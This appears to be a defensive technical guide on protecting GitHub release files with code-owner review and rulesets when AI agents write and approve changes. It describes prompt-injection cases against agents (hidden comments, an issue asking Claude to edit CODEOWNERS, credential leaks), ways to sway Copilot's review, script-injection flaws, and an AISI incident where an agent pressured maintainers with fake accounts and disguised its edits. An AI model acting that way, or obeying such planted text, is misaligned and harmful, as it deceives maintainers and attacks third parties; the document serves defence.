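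The wording also leaves out people who ask Copilot to add a commit to an existing pull request, since it covers only those who ask Copilot to create one. Suppose a developer opens a pull request, and Maria comments that Copilot should also update the release workflow. Copilot pushes the commit, and Maria approves. Maria did not open the pull request, ask Copilot to create it, or push last. The commit's co-author line would show Maria's part, but GitHub's description does not indicate that the rule would reject the approval.

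### Other companies' agents

People can also start Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex from GitHub, in a feature still in public preview. GitHub describes these agents as "subject to the same security protections, mitigations, and limitations" as Copilot's agent. GitHub lists the rule about requesters among those mitigations, so the rule very probably covers Claude and Codex, but the page on third-party agents does not mention it. A maintainer can check by asking each agent for a harmless change and seeing whether the requester's own approval allows a merge.

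The same products can run outside GitHub, for example in a terminal on a developer's computer. GitHub then has no record of who gave the instructions and can apply its rules based only on the account that opens the pull request. Two pull requests from Claude can therefore be subject to different rules, depending on how someone started Claude.

| How the agent works | Author on GitHub | Who cannot supply the required approval |
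|---|---|---|
| Copilot's agent, asked to create a pull request | Copilot | Copilot and the requester |
| Claude or Codex, started from GitHub | The agent | Very probably the agent and the requester |
| Any agent with a bot account the project created | The bot | The bot only |
| Any agent with a person's credentials | The person | The person |

Since August 2026, GitHub has let administrators require one more approval than usual for pull requests from the Copilot integration in Microsoft Teams. In a repository that normally needs two approvals, such a pull request needs three (GitHub, 2026). This requirement does not depend on identifying the requester. A project with its own bot could do the same with an automated check that counts approvals.

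### Approvals from Copilot

Copilot also reviews pull requests, through a separate feature from the agent that writes them. The review feature could only leave comments until September 2026, when GitHub opened a public preview that lets Copilot approve pull requests.

Every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready for approval, but this assessment alone has no effect on merging. If an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts toward the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the controls. Approvals are off by default. An enterprise can leave them off everywhere or let its organisations decide, and an organisation can let each repository decide. A repository administrator can also choose the file paths that Copilot may approve. If someone pushes a new commit, GitHub dismisses Copilot's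 approval.

GitHub does not say in that announcement or in its guide to Copilot reviews whether Copilot's approval can satisfy a code-owner requirement; both mention only the rule that sets the number of approvals. It seems unable to, because a code owner has to be a user or team with write access and Copilot submits its reviews as an app. The required reviewer rule counts only members of the named team, so Copilot should not be able to satisfy that either. Until GitHub clarifies this, a project that turns on Copilot approvals should exclude its release files from the permitted paths and test the setup in a spare repository, including with a pull request that changes both a permitted file and an excluded one.

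Copilot's approval could weaken the review of release files even if it never counts as an owner's. Suppose the date library requires two approvals, one of them from a code owner, and allows Copilot to approve every path. Maria's approval and Copilot's would meet the requirement, so the same setting that used to guarantee two human reviewers now guarantees one. If the maintainer's trace missed a script that the release runs, that script has no owner, so Copilot's approval could satisfy a requirement for one approval without any person having read the change.

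### The case for and against AI approval of release files

Supporters of letting Copilot's approval count can point to the volume of reviews. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese technology news article about GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' work, reports more than 60 million Copilot reviews by May 2026. Agents took part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. An owner who gets too many requests may approve them out of habit. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and in GitHub's tests two of Copilot's three review tiers took a median of about four minutes, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Many edits to release files are also routine, such as moving the runner to a newer version of Node.js. If Copilot could approve those, owners would have more time for the rest.

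The arguments against are stronger for these files than for ordinary code. One is that Copilot may not be independent of the author. By default, Copilot's agent asks Copilot's reviewer for a second opinion before it finishes a pull request, and tries to fix whatever the reviewer finds. Since August 2026, the reviewer can also give the agent's pull requests a full review when a project requests reviews automatically (GitHub, 2026). That approval may come from much the same system that already checked the work, which is more likely than an outsider to miss a problem it missed the first time. Using models from different companies would reduce this risk, since they tend to catch different bugs, but it would not give the reviewer any knowledge of the project that the author lacked.

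A pull request can change the instructions that Copilot follows when reviewing it. Copilot reads its custom instructions from the branch under review, so that people can try new ones before merging them. The instruction files include `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md`, `REVIEW.md` and several under `.github`. An attacker could edit `release.yml` and, in the same pull request, add a line to `REVIEW.md` that describes the new step as agreed policy. Because the release team owns those files, the pull request would still go to a person, but only if Copilot's approval could not replace that person's. The date library's CODEOWNERS file does not yet cover `GEMINI.md` and `REVIEW.md`, and it should. Claude refused to give a false approval in the attack that Sharma described, but a release process should not depend on reviewers always refusing.

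Repeated reviews make that dependence worse. Two runs of the same model on the same code can find different problems, and people can ask Copilot for another review. Someone whose change Copilot declines to approve could keep asking until a run misses the problem, whereas a human owner who has refused a change will remember it the next day.

Copilot's approval may not cover every file either. Qodo's *GitHub Copilot code review* says that GitHub excludes some file types from Copilot's reviews, including dependency management files. Qodo sells a competing review product, but the claim is easy to check. If it holds for `package-lock.json`, Copilot could approve a pull request without examining a replaced dependency, one of the dangerous edits in the inventory.

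The reviewer of a release file often needs to know things that are not in the repository, such as who is supposed to publish this month or why the project stopped using a certain action after an incident. @IT reports that GitHub's guide makes a similar point about agents' work in general, and recommends using automated review to filter changes before human review, not to replace it.

A project can get most of the benefit without any of these risks by letting Copilot comment but not approve. The owner then sees its findings before reading the change and can ignore the wrong ones. Letting Copilot approve would only allow changes to merge with fewer people. That may be worthwhile for documentation. Release files change far less often, so the owners would save little time, and a single wrong approval could affect every user of the package. If the owners are approving without reading, Copilot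 might be the more careful reviewer, but then the project has too few owners or too broad a rule, and should fix that first.

### Projects with one maintainer

These rules require a second person who can approve changes. If the date library has only one maintainer, nobody can approve that person's pull requests, so a rule that requires an approval will block all of them. The rule will also block changes the maintainer asks Copilot to make, because the maintainer's approval does not count. The required reviewer rule does not help a repository under a personal account, because personal accounts have no teams.

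The best solution is to add a second owner, who need not do any other work on the project. Two maintainers of small libraries could be code owners for each other's release files and expect a few review requests a month. Each would need write access to the other's repository, which is a risk, although the rules on the main branch would still apply to both.

A maintainer who can't find another reviewer can give the agent its own bot account and stay the only code owner. The bot writes the changes and the maintainer approves them, so the ordinary code-owner requirement works for everything the agent does. This is possible because the person who gives a bot account a task can also approve the result, which is a weakness in a larger team. With Copilot's agent, the maintainer would have to bypass the rules for each pull request, and someone who does that every day will soon do it without reviewing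 the changes.

An administrator can let the maintainer merge their own edits by adding only that person to the ruleset's bypass list, with the bypass limited to pull requests. This is reasonable as long as no agent ever uses the maintainer's account, because the agent would also have the exemption and could merge its own changes to `release.yml`.

A repository can also require a pull request but no approvals. wphillipmoore's *Repository Rulesets* documents this arrangement for a group of repositories, with code-owner review turned off. Changes to the main branch must go through a pull request and pass automated checks, and a separate ruleset protects version tags. The maintainer can read each change in one place before merging it but doesn't have to, and an agent with write access could merge a change the maintainer hasn't read.

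Copilot's approval could also replace that of the missing second reviewer, at least toward the required number of approvals. The maintainer could then keep a one-approval rule without bypassing it. But Copilot's comments provide the same second look, and the rule would give outsiders the impression that a second person had been involved.

None of these arrangements protects a sole maintainer whose account is stolen, because the same account controls the settings. A thief could remove the ruleset and merge anything. The second factor that npm can require before a staged version goes public protects better against this kind of theft than any approval rule.

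### A recommended configuration

For a project with a release team, a reasonable configuration is one ruleset that covers the main branch and every other branch the project releases from. Projects that store their settings as text can write most of its review rule with the parameter names in a reference page hosted by Mintlify:

```yaml
- type: pull_request
  parameters:
    required_approving_review_count: 1
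    require_code_owner_review: true
    require_last_push_approval: true
    dismiss_stale_reviews_on_push: true
```

The remaining settings depend on the project's teams and accounts. The table gives the reason for each part.

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request before merging | Required | Nobody can push an edit to `release.yml` straight to the branch |
| Approvals for any pull request | One | Ordinary code gets a reviewer without waiting for several |
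| Code-owner review | Required | The request to the release team becomes a block |
| Required reviewer rule for release files | Two approvals from the release team, or one if the team has fewer than four members | One approver is always someone who did not ask for the change, and a mistake in CODEOWNERS does not remove the team |
| Stale approvals | Dismissed | An approval covers only the changes the owner saw |
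| Approval of the latest push | Required from someone else | A reviewer who adds a commit cannot approve it |
| Dismissal of reviews | Release team only | A developer cannot remove an owner's objection |
| Bypass list | Empty, or one person for emergencies, through pull requests only | Every account on it can skip all the other rules |
| Copilot approvals | Off, or limited to paths without release files | GitHub has not stated how they interact with code ownership |
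| Agents' accounts | Separate from people's accounts and outside the release team | An agent cannot approve as an owner |

Requiring two approvals is the setting most likely to cause trouble. If one member of a three-person team asks Copilot for a change, only the other two can approve it, and a single absence stops the release. The table therefore recommends two approvals only for teams of four or more. A smaller team can require one approval and agree that whoever gives an agent a task won't approve the result. GitHub enforces at least part of that agreement for Copilot's pull requests, but for a bot account the team has to follow it voluntarily.

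## Which harms the review can stop and which never reach it

The recommended ruleset stops people from merging an edit to a release file until the release team approves it. It has no effect on harm that doesn't need a merge. After any incident, a maintainer can therefore check whether the harm came from an edit to an owned file, in a pull request to a protected branch, and could not happen until someone merged it. If so, an owner had a chance to stop it. Otherwise, GitHub either didn't request an owner's review or requested it too late to prevent the harm.

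Code-owner review can stop most bad edits by a project's own agents, but most of the large attacks on GitHub automation in 2026 never reached it, because the attackers used stolen credentials or found a workflow that ran their commands without a merge.

### An agent's honest mistake

Suppose the date library's maintainers want each release to include a downloadable archive, and Jonas asks an agent to add it. The upload needs write access to the repository, so the agent changes `contents: read` to `contents: write` at the top of `release.yml`. The upload works, but `npm ci`, which may run scripts from other people's packages, now runs in a job whose token can alter the repository. It would have been safer to put the upload in a separate job and give only that job write access.

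This case passes the test because the edit is in an owned file, the pull request goes to the main branch, and `release.yml` does nothing until someone publishes a release. A mistake is also easier to review than a deliberately harmful change, since the agent has no reason to disguise it and will often explain the new permission in the pull request description.

An agent on Jonas's computer can also make mistakes that never become pull requests. If Jonas is logged in to npm, the agent could run `npm publish` and release an unfinished version. No branch rule applies to that command, so Jonas should keep publishing credentials off that computer.

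### An agent misled by text it has read

Agents read issues, comments and web pages, and can follow text in them as if it were instructions from the user. Writing text to cause this is called prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for instructions in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but most agents receive. They found 43 attacks.

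Kings_Herald is a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent implement users' feature requests. One request for a new command contained hidden instructions to award the requester a million points whenever anyone used it and to keep this part secret during review, along with a suggestion to disguise the requester's name. If the agent had obeyed, there would have been a code change for someone to review, but it would have been in ordinary game code, which a release team wouldn't own. If a similar request led an agent to edit the date library's `tools/release/build.js`, GitHub would request a review from the release team.

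The owner would be at a disadvantage, however, because the issue on the web page would lack the sentence that explained the edit. An owner who sees an unexpected change to a release file can print the issue's full text, including any hidden comments:

```
gh issue view 21 --json body
```

Hidden text does not prove an attack, since about two thirds of the 2,281 hidden texts that Nakibly and Babo confirmed as written for AI were projects' notes to their own agents. For example, a pull request in pandas-stubs, a Python project, contained a harmless plan for splitting up the work, labelled as invisible to human reviewers.

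In 10 projects, 47 of these notes recorded an approval or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment could type a similar one. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, but they did not test whether the projects' tools check who wrote a note. A forged note can't satisfy GitHub's approval requirement, which counts only reviews, but it could lead an agent on the bypass list to merge. This is another reason to keep agents off that list.

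Twenty-seven of the 43 attacks had aims that did not need a merged edit, so code-owner review would not have prevented them. Nineteen of these tried to steal secrets from the agent's surroundings, and eight tried to make an agent give a false verdict, for example that an issue had passed triage (the first sorting of new reports). The other 16 attacks tried to use the agent for some side job, such as the points in Kings_Herald or starring the attacker's repositories.

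Attacks of this kind seem rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but that figure excludes visible instructions. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. It carried out none after they removed the HTML comments.

### An agent that acts maliciously

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded a case in July 2026 in which an agent attacked a real project without anyone asking it to. AISI had set agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

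In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to solve the exercise by getting malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, opened a pull request and used fake accounts to press a maintainer to approve it. One account posed as another person endorsing the change, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. When someone challenged the pull request in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

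A malicious pull request of this kind reaches code-owner review if it changes an owned file. If it changes no owned file, a rule that requires one approval for every pull request still blocks it until someone approves it. GitHub counts only approvals from people with write access, so fake accounts can't supply one, but they can wear down or mislead someone who can. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A required approval means a maintainer has to decide before the merge, but it can't improve their judgement.

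The case shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Some runs had a faulty task description that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI also could not establish when the agent understood its actions were real.

Other parts of the incident fail the test. The agent sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It also tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. In a separate incident that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. An agent can publish its own package there without any project's approval.

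### Workflows that run before the merge

Many projects run their tests on every pull request, so the proposed code runs before anyone has approved it. If the pull request comes from a branch in the project's own repository, GitHub normally takes the workflow file from that branch too. An edited workflow can therefore run with the repository's secrets before the release team has opened its review request. Pull requests from a fork, an outsider's own copy of the repository, are less dangerous because GitHub by default gives their test runs a read-only token and no stored secrets.

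GitHub guards against this by holding Copilot's workflow runs by default. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so the workflows wait until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows" in the pull request's merge box.

That click is separate from a code owner's approval. Anyone with write access can make it, so a developer who only wants the test results could start an edited workflow that the release team hasn't seen. In its guide to the agent's settings, GitHub advises people to inspect the changes first and to watch especially for edits in the workflow directory. They should also check the rest of the release-file inventory, since the tests may run a command that Copilot has added to `package.json`.

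Copilot can't find out whether its tests pass until someone approves the workflow run, which slows it down. In March 2026 GitHub began letting administrators skip this approval by turning off "Require approval for workflow runs". GitHub warns that this may let unreviewed code from Copilot gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

The date library has few pull requests and should keep the step. A busier project might reasonably want to drop it to get faster results, but removing the secrets from its test workflow would not make that safe. An agent can edit the workflow on its branch and name any secret stored for the whole repository. The project should first move important secrets to an environment, GitHub's name for a group of secrets with its own access rules, and allow only protected branches to use it. GitHub will then withhold those secrets from a workflow on the agent's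 branch, however the agent edits the file.

Restricting the secrets matters even more for agents that push through a developer's account or a project's own bot account, because GitHub normally starts the workflows for those pushes immediately.

### Stolen credentials and unprotected branches

A thief with a developer's access token can use the same mechanism by adding a workflow to a branch and collecting the secrets when it runs. Whether code-owner review helps depends on which branch the thief chooses.

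Some attackers push straight to the main branch. In October 2026, two accounts added a workflow called `security-audit.yml` to repositories they could modify. The workflow sent the repositories' credentials to an outside server and performed no audit. Researchers at the security firm Socket found the file in tens of thousands of repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*. One of the repositories belonged to Uber, where an account still had write access because its holder had originally written the project. In May 2026, attackers used fake automated commits to put malicious workflows into more than 5,500 repositories within six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack*.

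A ruleset that requires pull requests would prevent someone who stole an account with only write access from pushing directly to the main branch. The thief would have to open a pull request, and GitHub would ask the release team to review it. The ruleset would not stop a thief with an administrator's account. Projects should also withdraw write access from people who no longer need it.

Attackers can avoid the main branch. Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infected npm packages in September 2025, used stolen tokens to add a secret-stealing workflow on a new branch. A campaign called Gheist did much the same in autumn 2026. The security firm Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026). The attackers never had to merge anything,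 so code owners received no review requests. One version of the campaign's tool could also reach secrets stored in environments, so moving a secret to an environment protects it only if the environment restricts which branches can use it.

Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has partly defended against this by holding public-repository workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious (GitHub, 2026). A collaborator with write access has to approve the run while signed in to the website, so a stolen token alone isn't enough to release it. Every Gheist run that Wiz examined in public repositories stayed on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. The hold doesn't cover private repositories, where Wiz saw the workflows run.

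The hold also depends on GitHub recognising the attack. In November 2026 another campaign, wfx-loot, ran its code in more than 1,800 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). Most of these were presumably public, since the researchers said the campaign might also be running in private repositories they couldn't see. If most were public, the hold missed many of the runs. The attacker usually reversed the change within a minute and deleted the run and its logs, so a maintainer who looked at the files later would have found nothing wrong.

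The wfx-loot script also forged passing status checks, the results that automated tests report to GitHub, to get past branch protection. If a project counts approvals with its own automated check, a thief who can forge test results might be able to forge that check's result too, so it is safer to require approvals through GitHub's built-in review rules.

A newer control limits who can start workflows, which by default is everyone with write access. In June, GitHub (2026) released workflow execution protections in public preview. They let an administrator list which people, roles and apps may trigger runs, and which events may trigger them. The date library could let its agent's bot account push code without letting it run workflows. This would stop a thief who stole the bot's token from running workflows, but not one who stole Maria's, if Maria is on the list. An administrator can first use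 a trial mode that shows what the rules would block without blocking it.

The date library's release workflow has a related weakness. The workflow starts when someone publishes a release, and a release can point to any commit, including one on an unreviewed branch. GitHub then uses the version of `release.yml` in that commit, so a person or an agent with write access could publish the package without merging anything. A ruleset that restricts who can create version tags prevents this, provided that it doesn't allow agents to create them.

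### Outsiders' text and workflows that are already merged

Someone with no access to a repository can open an issue or a pull request, and many workflows start automatically in response. If a merged workflow handles the text of that issue or pull request unsafely, the outsider can make it run commands without changing any file on the main branch.

*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, details such an attack on their employer, the monitoring company Datadog. The attacker was hackerbot-claw, the automated account that Sharma described. One of Datadog's workflows listed the files a pull request had changed and put their names directly into a command. This allowed script injection through a filename instead of a pull request title. The attacker opened a pull request that added a file with a command in its name. That attempt failed, but a second pull request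 worked 15 seconds after it opened, before any reviewer could have responded.

The workflow's token had write access to the repository, and two minutes later the attacker had pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. Datadog's other settings prevented anything worse. Its rulesets required pull requests for the main branch and restricted changes to version tags, and its organisation settings stopped workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The attacker could not access any important secrets. The engineers merged a fix the same day.

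The same campaign did much more damage to Trivy, a security scanner. The attacker stole a token from one of its workflows and was pushing commits directly 19 minutes later, according to InfoQ (2026). The attacker then made the repository private and deleted 178 releases. Code-owner review couldn't have stopped those deletions, because deleting a release doesn't involve a pull request.

These attacks often exploit a trigger called `pull_request_target`. It starts a workflow when someone opens a pull request, but uses the workflow file from the project's own branch and gives the run the project's token and secrets. This is reasonable for adding a label, but dangerous when the workflow also downloads and runs the outsider's code. Since June 2026, version 7 of `actions/checkout` has blocked the common forms of this by default, and GitHub (2026) planned to add the same protection to older supported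 versions in July. The date library would have received the change automatically through the `@v6` tag, but a project that had pinned an older version would have needed to update it.

Workflows that run AI agents have a similar problem, since an agent may obey an instruction in an issue or a pull request title. In April 2026, researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that three agents would reveal credentials this way, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Anthropic's security reviewer and Google's Gemini agent posted keys in public comments. Copilot's agent revealed four credentials after someone assigned it an issue with a hidden instruction, despite GitHub's three built-in layers of protection.

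The code owners would have received no review request in these cases, because nobody had to change an owned file. Code-owner review can help only earlier, when someone adds or edits the vulnerable workflow. Datadog found that 38% of organisations have a workflow open to script injection or dangerous triggers, so many such flaws get past whatever review those organisations have. The flaw can also be years old, so the current owners may never have read it. A project that introduces code ownership should have the owners review the existing workflows once, since GitHub will request their review only for future changes.

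Hackerbot-claw also tried to get an agent to change the ownership rules. Two hours after the first attack, it opened two issues in another Datadog repository, where Claude sorts new reports. One told Claude to add a line to the end of the CODEOWNERS file that made a team named after the attacker the owner of every file. Hamsen and colleagues note that this would not have given the attacker any permissions, because no such team existed. But if someone had merged the line, it would have replaced every real owner with a nonexistent one, and Valtman found that GitHub then lets almost anyone with write access approve changes.

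Claude recognised the attack and ignored it, and the workflow lacked the permissions to get such an edit merged anyway. The limited permissions are the more reliable protection. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may resist better, but a project can avoid relying on that by running the agent in a step without sensitive secrets and giving it only the tools it needs, which for an agent that sorts issues would not include a way to edit CODEOWNERS.

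### Actions that change behind an unchanged label

Anyone who takes over an action's repository can move its labels, including the `v6` label that `release.yml` relies on.

In May 2026, attackers moved every version label in the repository of `actions-cool/issues-helper`, an action for managing issues, to a malicious commit that collected credentials from the runner, according to The Hacker News. They did the same to 15 labels of a second action by the same maintainers. Any workflow that referred to either action by version would run the malicious code the next time it started. In March 2025, attackers had moved the version labels of `tj-actions/changed-files`, which lists the files a pull request changes, to code that printed secrets in workflow logs.

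The projects that used these actions had no pull request to review. Only workflows pinned to a known good commit were safe. Pinning also restores code-owner review, because the project has to edit an owned file to adopt new code.

The owner of the date library's workflow should open the action's repository and confirm that the commit behind the new identifier is part of its main history or an official release. The malicious commit in the actions-cool attack was outside the action's normal history. GitHub can present a commit from a fork as if it belonged to the original repository, and Hamsen and colleagues list pinning to such a commit among the ways attackers try to trick maintainers.

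### Releases that contain files missing from the repository

Code-owner review covers the files in a repository, but users often install an archive or package built from them instead. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. The attacker had spent years becoming one of its maintainers. The release archives contained a modified build script that was missing from the public repository, and this script activated malicious code hidden in the project's test files.

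A code owner could have examined the test files, though they looked like ordinary compressed data. The script that made them dangerous never appeared in a pull request. A maintainer who prepared the release archive on a personal computer could add anything to it after the last review.

The date library is less exposed because its workflow builds the package from the files in the repository. That protects users only if every release comes from the workflow. As long as Maria can also publish from a laptop, a thief with Maria's npm credentials can publish a package that may not match any commit. Publishing controls can block releases made outside the workflow.

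### Coverage of each case

In the table, an owner counts as asked only if GitHub would request the review before the harm happened. The answers assume the project uses the CODEOWNERS file and ruleset recommended above.

| Case | Would an owner have been asked? | Control that applies |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a mistake in a release file | Yes | Code-owner review |
| Hidden text leads an agent to edit a release file | Yes | Code-owner review, including the full text of the issue |
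| An agent submits malicious code and presses for approval (AISI incident, 2026) | Yes, if it changed an owned file | Code-owner review, and a required approval for all other files |
| An agent publishes a package directly | No | Publishing credentials that agents can't reach |
| Copilot's edited workflow runs before the merge | Possibly too late | "Approve and run workflows", and secrets that only protected branches can use |
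| A thief pushes a workflow to the main branch (`security-audit.yml`, 2026) | Yes, because the ruleset forces a pull request, unless the thief has an administrator's account | Required pull requests, and removal of unneeded write access |
| A thief adds a workflow on another branch (Shai-Hulud, 2025; Gheist, 2026) | No | Secrets that only protected branches can use, and limits on who can start workflows |
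| Someone publishes a release from an unreviewed commit | No | Restrictions on creating version tags |
| An outsider's pull request exploits a merged workflow (Datadog and Trivy, 2026) | No, only when someone added or edited the workflow | Safe handling of outsiders' text, and minimal permissions |
| An outsider's text makes an agent reveal credentials (April 2026) | No | No sensitive secrets in the agent's step, and few tools |
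| An action's label moves to malicious code (tj-actions, 2025; actions-cool, 2026) | No | Pinning |
| A release contains a file missing from the repository (xz, 2024) | No | Publishing only through the reviewed workflow |

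## What reviewers notice and miss in changes to automation

Once GitHub has asked a code owner to review a change, the outcome depends on what that person notices, and a dangerous edit to a workflow file can look harmless. On 18 June 2026, for example, someone merged a pull request that updated the automation in a public repository belonging to Snowflake, a cloud data company. The new version allowed script injection through the title of an issue, which code in the old version had prevented.

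### The Snowflake change

The repository holds a connector that lets programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform use Snowflake. SC Media's *Wiz agent finds Snowflake repo flaw in code co-authored by GitHub Copilot* (2026) explains that one of the repository's workflows, `jira_issue.yml`, created a ticket in Jira, Snowflake's internal task tracker, whenever someone opened an issue on GitHub. The ticket used the issue's title, which anyone with a GitHub account could write.

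Wiz (2026), the security firm that found the flaw, published the old and new code. This is the core of the old version:

```yaml
env:
  ISSUE_TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
run: jq -n --arg title "$ISSUE_TITLE" ...
```

The first two lines put the title into an environment variable, a named value that a program can look up while it runs. The last line passes the variable to `jq`, a tool that builds JSON data. The shell (the program that interprets the commands) works out where each command begins and ends before it looks up the variable, so it treats anything in the title as plain text.

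The new version put the title directly into the command:

```yaml
run: |
  TITLE=$(echo '${{ github.event.issue.title }}' | sed ...)
```

Someone reading this line from left to right would see several signs of care. The title is inside single quotes, so the shell takes it literally. The `echo` command only prints text. Then `sed`, a find-and-replace tool, puts a backslash before every quotation mark in that output so that later commands won't misread it. This normal precaution is called escaping.

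But the line doesn't take effect from left to right:

1. GitHub replaces the expression in `${{ }}` with the issue's title, which produces a finished script.
2. The shell reads that script and uses the quotation marks to decide which parts are text and which are commands.
3. The shell runs `echo` and sends the output to `sed`, which escapes the quotation marks.

The escaping happens in step 3, after the shell has determined what to execute in step 2. Suppose a user opens an issue called "Can't connect after upgrade". The apostrophe ends the quoted text after "Can", and the shell parses the rest of the title as part of the script, so the step fails. Someone who understood the mistake could put a working command after the apostrophe, and the runner would execute it. A maintainer who tested the workflow with a title that had no apostrophe would have seen it work.

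The workflow also had a condition that seemed to restrict who could start the job. Its main part was:

```yaml
github.event.pull_request.user.login != 'whitesource-for-github-com[bot]'
```

The condition compares the pull request author's name with a bot's name and lets the job run if they differ. When someone opens an issue, however, there is no pull request to look up, and GitHub uses an empty value instead of reporting an error. An empty value always differs from the bot's name, so the condition was always true. Checking the issue's author instead would have kept out one bot and still admitted everybody else. The condition was presumably meant to avoid creating tickets for that bot's issues, but a hurried reader could mistake it for access control.

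GitHub Advanced Security, a set of automated security tools, scanned the final version of the pull request, including this file, and did not flag the flaw. Five days after the merge, an autonomous AI agent that Wiz uses for security research found it. The agent obtained the workflow's Jira credential, which gave read access to Snowflake's projects on engineering, security compliance and bug bounties. Snowflake restored the old method the same day and replaced the credential the next day. It found no evidence that anyone else had gained access.

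### Who wrote and approved it

According to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw*, the unsafe line came from a commit dated 25 August 2025, which GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer. Copilot Autofix, an AI tool that suggests fixes for problems GitHub's scanner finds, changed a different file in the same pull request. The first news reports blamed the tool for the flaw because the merged commit listed it as a co-author. It was listed because Snowflake had squashed the pull request, which combines all its commits into one and keeps the name of every contributor.

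GitHub says that a human wrote the vulnerable code. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, agreed in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* that Copilot had not created those lines. Wiz's corrected post still says it is unclear whether the engineer had help from AI. The commit history can't show this, because developers who use an AI tool on their own computer usually commit the result under their own name. Wiz also says that Copilot Autofix reviewed the change and raised no alarm, but GitHub denies that Autofix reviewed it.

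Less is known about the human review. Neither Wiz nor The Next Web names the person who approved the pull request. *The Snowflake Copilot Autofix Incident* (2026), a blog post from Unblocked, which sells a code review product, says that a human reviewer approved it but offers no evidence. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded a CODEOWNERS file in the repository in May 2025, but the record doesn't show which files the rules covered or whether Snowflake required an owner's approval. A code owner may have read the line and missed the flaw, or no owner may have been required to review it.

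### Reviews with and without a security instruction

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested how often people notice security flaws in code review. They gave 150 volunteers, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, a code change to review online. The change was 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service, with two flaws planted by the researchers. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

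All the volunteers reviewed the same code, but the researchers randomly assigned them different instructions. They told one group nothing about security. They told a second group that they were interested in security issues and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups got the same instructions as the second, plus a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items chosen to fit the code.

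| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Each reviewer had two flaws to find. The 33 people without the instruction found 8 of 66 (12%), and the 41 who received only the instruction found 44 of 82 (54%). The chance of finding a given flaw was therefore a little over four times as high with the instruction, which is a very large effect for a few sentences. The paper's abstract describes detection as eight times as probable, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are flaws found divided by flaws missed. The odds were about 0.14 (8 to 58) without the instruction and about 1.16 (44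 to 38) with it, a ratio of roughly eight.

The checklists made no measurable difference, though the groups were small enough that a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 thought it had helped. Some people looked at the list only after finishing their review, and others ignored it. Among those who had a checklist and still missed MD5, the most common explanation was that they hadn't known enough, and a question about whether an encryption method is safe doesn't help someone who wrongly believes that it is.

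Inattention explained more of the misses in the error log. Reviewers who had received no security instruction most often said they had been focusing on something else, such as readability. The only one of them who found the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. A release team could do the same by circulating short accounts of real incidents that show the dangerous line next to its safe equivalent. General guidance may not reach the people who need it. In July 2025, a month before the engineer's commit, GitHub had published a warning about the pattern in the Snowflake workflow.

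Developers may also overestimate how often they look for security flaws. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners what kinds of problems they focus on when reviewing code, and only nine mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it. A maintainer shouldn't assume that an owner will look for security problems without being asked, even if the owner sincerely claims to.

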